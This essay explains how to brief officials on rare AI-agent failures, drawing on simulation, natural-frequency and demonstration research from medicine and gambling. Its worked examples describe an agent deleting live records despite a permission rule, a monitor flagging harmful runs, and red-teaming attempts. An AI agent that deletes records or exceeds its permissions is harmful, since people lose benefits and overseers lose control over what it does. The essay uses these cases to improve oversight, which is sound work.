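Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tested this method on seven well-known probability problems. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three, but many people think it makes no difference. Someone who plays 30 simulated games and always switches will win about 20, and can get the right answer without understanding why.

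Participants with varying knowledge of statistics answered seven problems with and without simulated outcomes. After the simulations, even those who knew little statistics gave accurate answers, and many preferred learning this way. The same was true in a second experiment, in which people used a statistical analysis to judge investments. Soyer explains in *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, a working-paper version of the study, that the design for the seven problems allowed comparisons within the same person as well as between groups. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come only from differences in ability between groups.

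Simulation can also convey investment risk. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) studied a "risk tool" that lets investors sample a fund's possible returns. Reviews of the study report that sampling past returns improved investors' perception of risk and their decisions, compared with static graphs. Better decisions can be less cautious, because someone who overestimates the chance of a loss should invest more after seeing accurate outcomes. *Experiences and descriptions of financial uncertainty* (Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig, 2019) offers an online version in which people divide money between a risky and a riskless investment after learning about the risk in one of four ways.

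An investor learns something from every draw of a fund's returns, since each year brings a gain or a loss, but most draws from a model of a rare failure show only a task that went normally. If the failure rate is 1%, about six in ten people who draw 50 outcomes will see no failure, just as in real use. After 300 draws, only 5% will have seen none. Even after 500, most people will have seen two to nine failures, so the risk will look like 0.4% to some and 1.8% to others.

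In the gambling experiments, Hau and colleagues found that most of the description–experience gap for a 10% chance of a large loss disappeared once people had made enough draws. But someone would need about 300,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. At one draw a second, that would take 83 hours.

Designers can fix the number of failures people see instead of leaving it to chance. For a 1% risk, they might shuffle 100 outcomes that include exactly one failure and show everyone all 100. Everyone then sees the right rate, but they may also learn that a failure is always followed by a long safe period, which is false if failures are independent.

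For much rarer events, designers can show the failure more often than it happens, perhaps once in ten draws, and state its true frequency on the screen. Without the stated frequency, people would think the failure was common. Even with it, they may still overestimate how often the failure happens. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues found that people relied less on labels after seeing many outcomes.

A simulation can also be wrong about the risk itself. Hogarth and Soyer argue that a clear description is better than misleading experience, and that valid experience is useful mainly when the description is hard to understand. If nobody has measured how often an agent deletes records, the simulation's designer has to guess. An official who read "our guess is one in 1,000" would know it was a guess, but if they watched a thousand simulated tasks, they might remember the rate as something they had seen.

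### Trials with doctors, pharmacists and vaccine-hesitant adults

Another solution to the small-sample problem is to show a whole group of people at once. Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues (2022), in *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, did this with 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists in Germany. All of them regularly prescribed strong opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer, although there is little evidence that these drugs help such patients in the long term.

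The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to a fact box or a simulation. The fact box was a table that compared the benefits and harms per 100 patients with those for patients on other painkillers or a placebo. Doctors who got the simulation pressed a play button and watched the same benefits and harms develop over 12 simulated months of treatment.

Immediately afterwards, the doctors estimated six of the figures they had seen. Both formats increased the number of correct estimates, and neither was consistently better. The only clear difference was that, among pain specialists, 30.0% of those who saw the fact box correctly estimated the risk of falls and fractures, compared with 14.7% of those who watched the simulation.

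Nine months later, 214 of the general practitioners and 212 of the pain specialists answered again about their prescribing. In both groups, doctors who had watched the simulation reported giving strong opioids to fewer patients than those who had seen the fact box. After adjustment for what they prescribed before the trial, the difference was 1.9 patients per 100 for general practitioners and 2.0 for pain specialists. The differences for weak opioids were larger, at 4.9 and 3.2 patients per 100.

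Similar results in two separate groups make a fluke less likely, but the researchers did not check prescription records. Instead, they showed each doctor their stated prescribing intention and asked how far they had departed from it, so a doctor who wanted to look consistent could leave the figure unchanged. The simulation also showed benefits and harms changing over time, while the fact box was a fixed table. The doctors may have responded to this information about timing, and a table with a row for each month might have worked just as well. Fewer than 5% of the doctors ran the simulation more than once or used its filters, so most had very little simulated experience.

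Another trial from the same research project gives simulation less support. Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021), in *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, randomly assigned 300 German pharmacists to the same two formats. The fact box produced more accurate estimates on two of the six questions. After nine months, the two groups did not differ in how often they reported recommending any of four alternatives to opioids, such as physiotherapy.

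Wegwarth and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the simulation was more effective at changing what pharmacists recommended, because the simulation group significantly increased three of its recommendations and the fact-box group only one. This is weak evidence, because a change can be significant in one group and not in another even though the two changes barely differ. Some of the changes were also tiny. For example, the simulation group's average for physiotherapy rose from 25.9 to 26.8 patients per 100. Only 133 pharmacists took part in the follow-up.

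Both trials also show that it is hard to correct a firm belief with a number. According to the evidence on the screen, 41 of 100 patients get substantial pain relief from long-term opioids. Before the trial, pharmacists put the number at about 84 on average. Minutes after seeing the correct figure, those who saw the fact box still said 67 on average, and those who used the simulation said 73. Fewer than one in ten doctors came close to the right answer. They may have trusted what they had seen in their own patients, or the pandemic may have left them too tired to read carefully, as the researchers suggest.

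Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, studied risks much closer in size to a rare AI failure. In spring 2022 they surveyed 1,255 unvaccinated German residents who were undecided about a COVID-19 vaccine. Participants either read a text or used an interactive simulation. Both gave the same figures for infection, hospital treatment and death among 100,000 vaccinated and 100,000 unvaccinated people, and the vaccine's possible side effects.

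| Change after the information | Simulation | Text |
|---|---|---|
| More favourable view of the vaccine's benefits and harms | 32.6% | 18.0% |
| Less favourable view of its benefits and harms | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Stronger intention to get vaccinated | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Weaker intention to get vaccinated | 9.7% | 10.8% |

The simulation changed people's opinion of the vaccine much more than their willingness to have it. Health workers, whom a new German law required to be vaccinated, were more likely than other participants to improve their opinion of the vaccine but less likely to become more willing to have it. This may be because they resented the requirement.

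The two groups also differed before they saw the information. In the simulation group, 55.0% thought that the harms outweighed the benefits, compared with 47.8% of the text group. Wegwarth and colleagues think this made the simulation look less effective than it was. It could also have made the simulation look more effective, since people who start with a low opinion have more room to raise it. The researchers adjusted for the difference. They measured intentions only immediately before and after people saw the information, and did not find out who got vaccinated.

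In these medical trials, researchers could call a change in behaviour an improvement because guidelines and clinical evidence already favoured fewer opioids and more vaccinations. No comparable standard exists for how closely officials should supervise an AI agent. If a simulation makes a minister more cautious without making the minister's estimates more accurate, the added caution alone doesn't show whether the decision improved.

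### Frequencies and pictures

The fact boxes used counts because people often misunderstand probabilities. Suppose that one in 1,000 runs of an AI agent is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. Many people would wrongly say that a flagged run has about a 90% chance of being harmful.

The chance that a flagged run is harmful is easier to work out with natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts of a group and its subgroups. In 10,000 runs of an AI agent, ten are harmful, and the monitor flags nine of them. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless runs. So only nine of the roughly 509 flagged runs, or about 2%, are harmful. An official who expected 90% of flagged runs to be harmful might shut the agent down after the first alarm, then ignore the monitor after a week of false alarms.

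*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* tested medical students on four Bayesian reasoning problems. They got 7% right when the problems used probabilities and 45% right when they used natural frequencies. The format mattered most in one task, where 1% of answers were right with probabilities and 59% with natural frequencies. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review of this research, concludes that pictures also help, although researchers still disagree about why any of these methods work.

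Many people get such problems wrong even with frequencies, as the title of *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* indicates. Whoever briefs an official should therefore give the calculated answer, along with the counts so that anyone can check it. Hogarth and Soyer (2015) make the related point that people who present forecasts often don't realise how little feeling for probability their audience has.

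Counts can mislead if the size of the group changes. Some readers will think that 20 failures in 100,000 tasks is worse than one in 5,000, although the rates are equal, so a briefing should use the same denominator throughout. A grid of 100 squares works well for showing the side effects of opioids but is too small to show a risk of one in 5,000. A page of 5,000 dots with one in red can show that risk, as long as the red dot is the same size as the others and readers see the whole page.

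### Demonstrations, exercises and incident databases

In an AI demonstration, officials watch a real system fail, live or in a recording. Critics object that this shows what can happen but not how often. If an agent deletes records once in 1,000 tasks, a presenter who runs 3,000 tasks has a 95% chance of recording at least one deletion. That recording will look the same as one of an agent that deletes records every time. Results from staged tests and actual use can differ greatly, as they did between Anthropic's simulation of Claude Mythos 5 and its search of past transcripts.

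Demonstrations are still useful when people doubt that a failure is possible. A department might leave its agent unsupervised because the supplier says that a permission rule makes it impossible to delete live records. If testers get the agent to delete a live record with that rule in place, the claim is false, and the department doesn't need a failure rate to know that it should stop relying on it. The testers need to use the department's own settings, because a deletion under looser permissions wouldn't show whether the rule works.

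The department needs a failure rate once it has to decide how much to spend. A minister who has only seen that a deletion is possible can't tell whether to hire two clerks or two hundred to check the agent's work.

A demonstration in which nothing goes wrong can mislead too. If a minister watches 20 tasks go well, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Letting officials test a system themselves under an expert's supervision has the same weakness. They can choose tasks they care about and see that nobody has staged the results, but they will rarely find an unusual failure in an afternoon. Most of the red teamers in Gray Swan's records never got a system to misbehave, and an official who tries and fails may leave thinking that nobody could. The supervisor can reduce this risk by first letting the official try ordinary tasks, then replaying known failures and explaining how many attempts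 each one took to find.

In a crisis exercise, officials act out their response to an invented incident. This gives them useful practice and can expose gaps, such as a department where nobody on the night shift can revoke an AI agent's access. But it provides no evidence about how likely the incident is, because whoever wrote the script decided it would happen. Officials may still think the incident is more likely afterwards, because they can now easily imagine it.

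An engaging format may still teach people more than a text does. *Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild* describes a randomised trial in a public park. Some participants played a virtual-reality game that showed how vaccination protects a whole community, and others got the same information as text and pictures. Among those who were not already certain to accept a hypothetical new vaccine, willingness to accept it rose by 9.3 points out of 100 after the game and 3.3 after the text. The novelty of the headset may explain part of the difference, and the participants' stated intentions may not last.

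To find out whether an exercise improves officials' judgment, researchers could randomly assign some officials to take part and others to read the same scenario, then ask both groups how likely various failures are and compare the answers with measured rates. Several months later, they could check whether the officials' departments had changed any permissions. Officials' comments after an exercise are much weaker evidence than such a trial, since everyone may find the day eye-opening only because it was well run.

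Incident databases are cheaper than exercises and cover many more kinds of failure. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) describes a classroom activity in which students explored the database and answered surveys before and after. Students found it useful for learning about incidents that were new to them, and the researchers think it may have shifted their thinking towards safety and accountability. The study covered one class at one institution, and the researchers hope the database will be used more widely, so it is more an organiser's account than an independent test.

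The researchers hoped that the database would help future AI developers overcome "failures of imagination", and this is probably its best use. A department can search it for incidents involving similar agents and then test whether its own agent fails in the same ways. But the department cannot calculate a failure rate from the database or from public complaints.

### A briefing on one rare failure

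These methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose a minister must decide whether an AI agent may change people's benefit records without a clerk's approval. The department handles 500,000 such tasks a year. The briefing below uses invented numbers.

| Part of the briefing | What the minister sees |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A two-minute recording of a test. The agent merges the records of two people with the same name and deletes a valid claim. |
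| Frequency | The agent made this mistake in 4 of 20,000 tasks, or 1 in 5,000. At that rate it would delete about 100 valid claims a year. The true number could be anywhere from 27 to 256. |
| Comparison | Clerks made the same mistake 10 times in 500,000 tasks last year. |
| Test conditions | Testers picked tasks at random from last year's requests and ran them on a copy of the records. The agent had permission to delete records, and no clerk checked its work. Testers compared the records before and after every task. |
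| System and date | Testers used version 3.2 between 2 and 13 November 2026. The supplier released version 3.3 on 1 December. |

The recording shows the minister what the failure looks like, whereas a live session of 50 ordinary tasks would have a 99% chance of showing no deletion. The frequency should stay on the screen while the recording plays, so that the minister doesn't take one deletion as typical. The minister should also see the yearly total, because the same risk sounds negligible as "1 in 5,000" but not as "100 families lose their benefits."

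Without the comparison with clerks, the minister might reject the agent for making any errors at all, or approve it on the assumption that people make just as many. The agent makes about ten times as many errors as the clerks, and even its lowest plausible figure, 27, is well above the clerks' 10.

The test conditions show where the figures apply. The testers chose ordinary tasks at random, so the minister can use the rate to predict failures in ordinary work. This would be wrong if they had chosen tasks to make the agent fail. The rate would also not apply if the department later let the agent change tax records too. The testers compared the records themselves instead of relying on the agent's account of what it had done.

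The details may also suggest a better option than accepting or rejecting the agent. Suppose all four deletions happened when two people had the same name, which was true of 400 of the 20,000 tasks. The minister could send such cases, about 10,000 a year, to clerks and let the agent handle the rest. That would prevent every kind of deletion seen in the tests, but it would not prove that the remaining work was safe. By the rule of three, 19,600 tasks without a deletion are still compatible with up to 75 deletions a year.

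The minister should get the briefing before the agent starts work, since warnings have less effect after a period of safe use. The department also can't assume that version 3.3 makes the same mistakes as version 3.2. It should keep using 3.2 until testers have run the same 20,000 tasks on 3.3, plus some new tasks in case the supplier has fixed only the failures it was told about.
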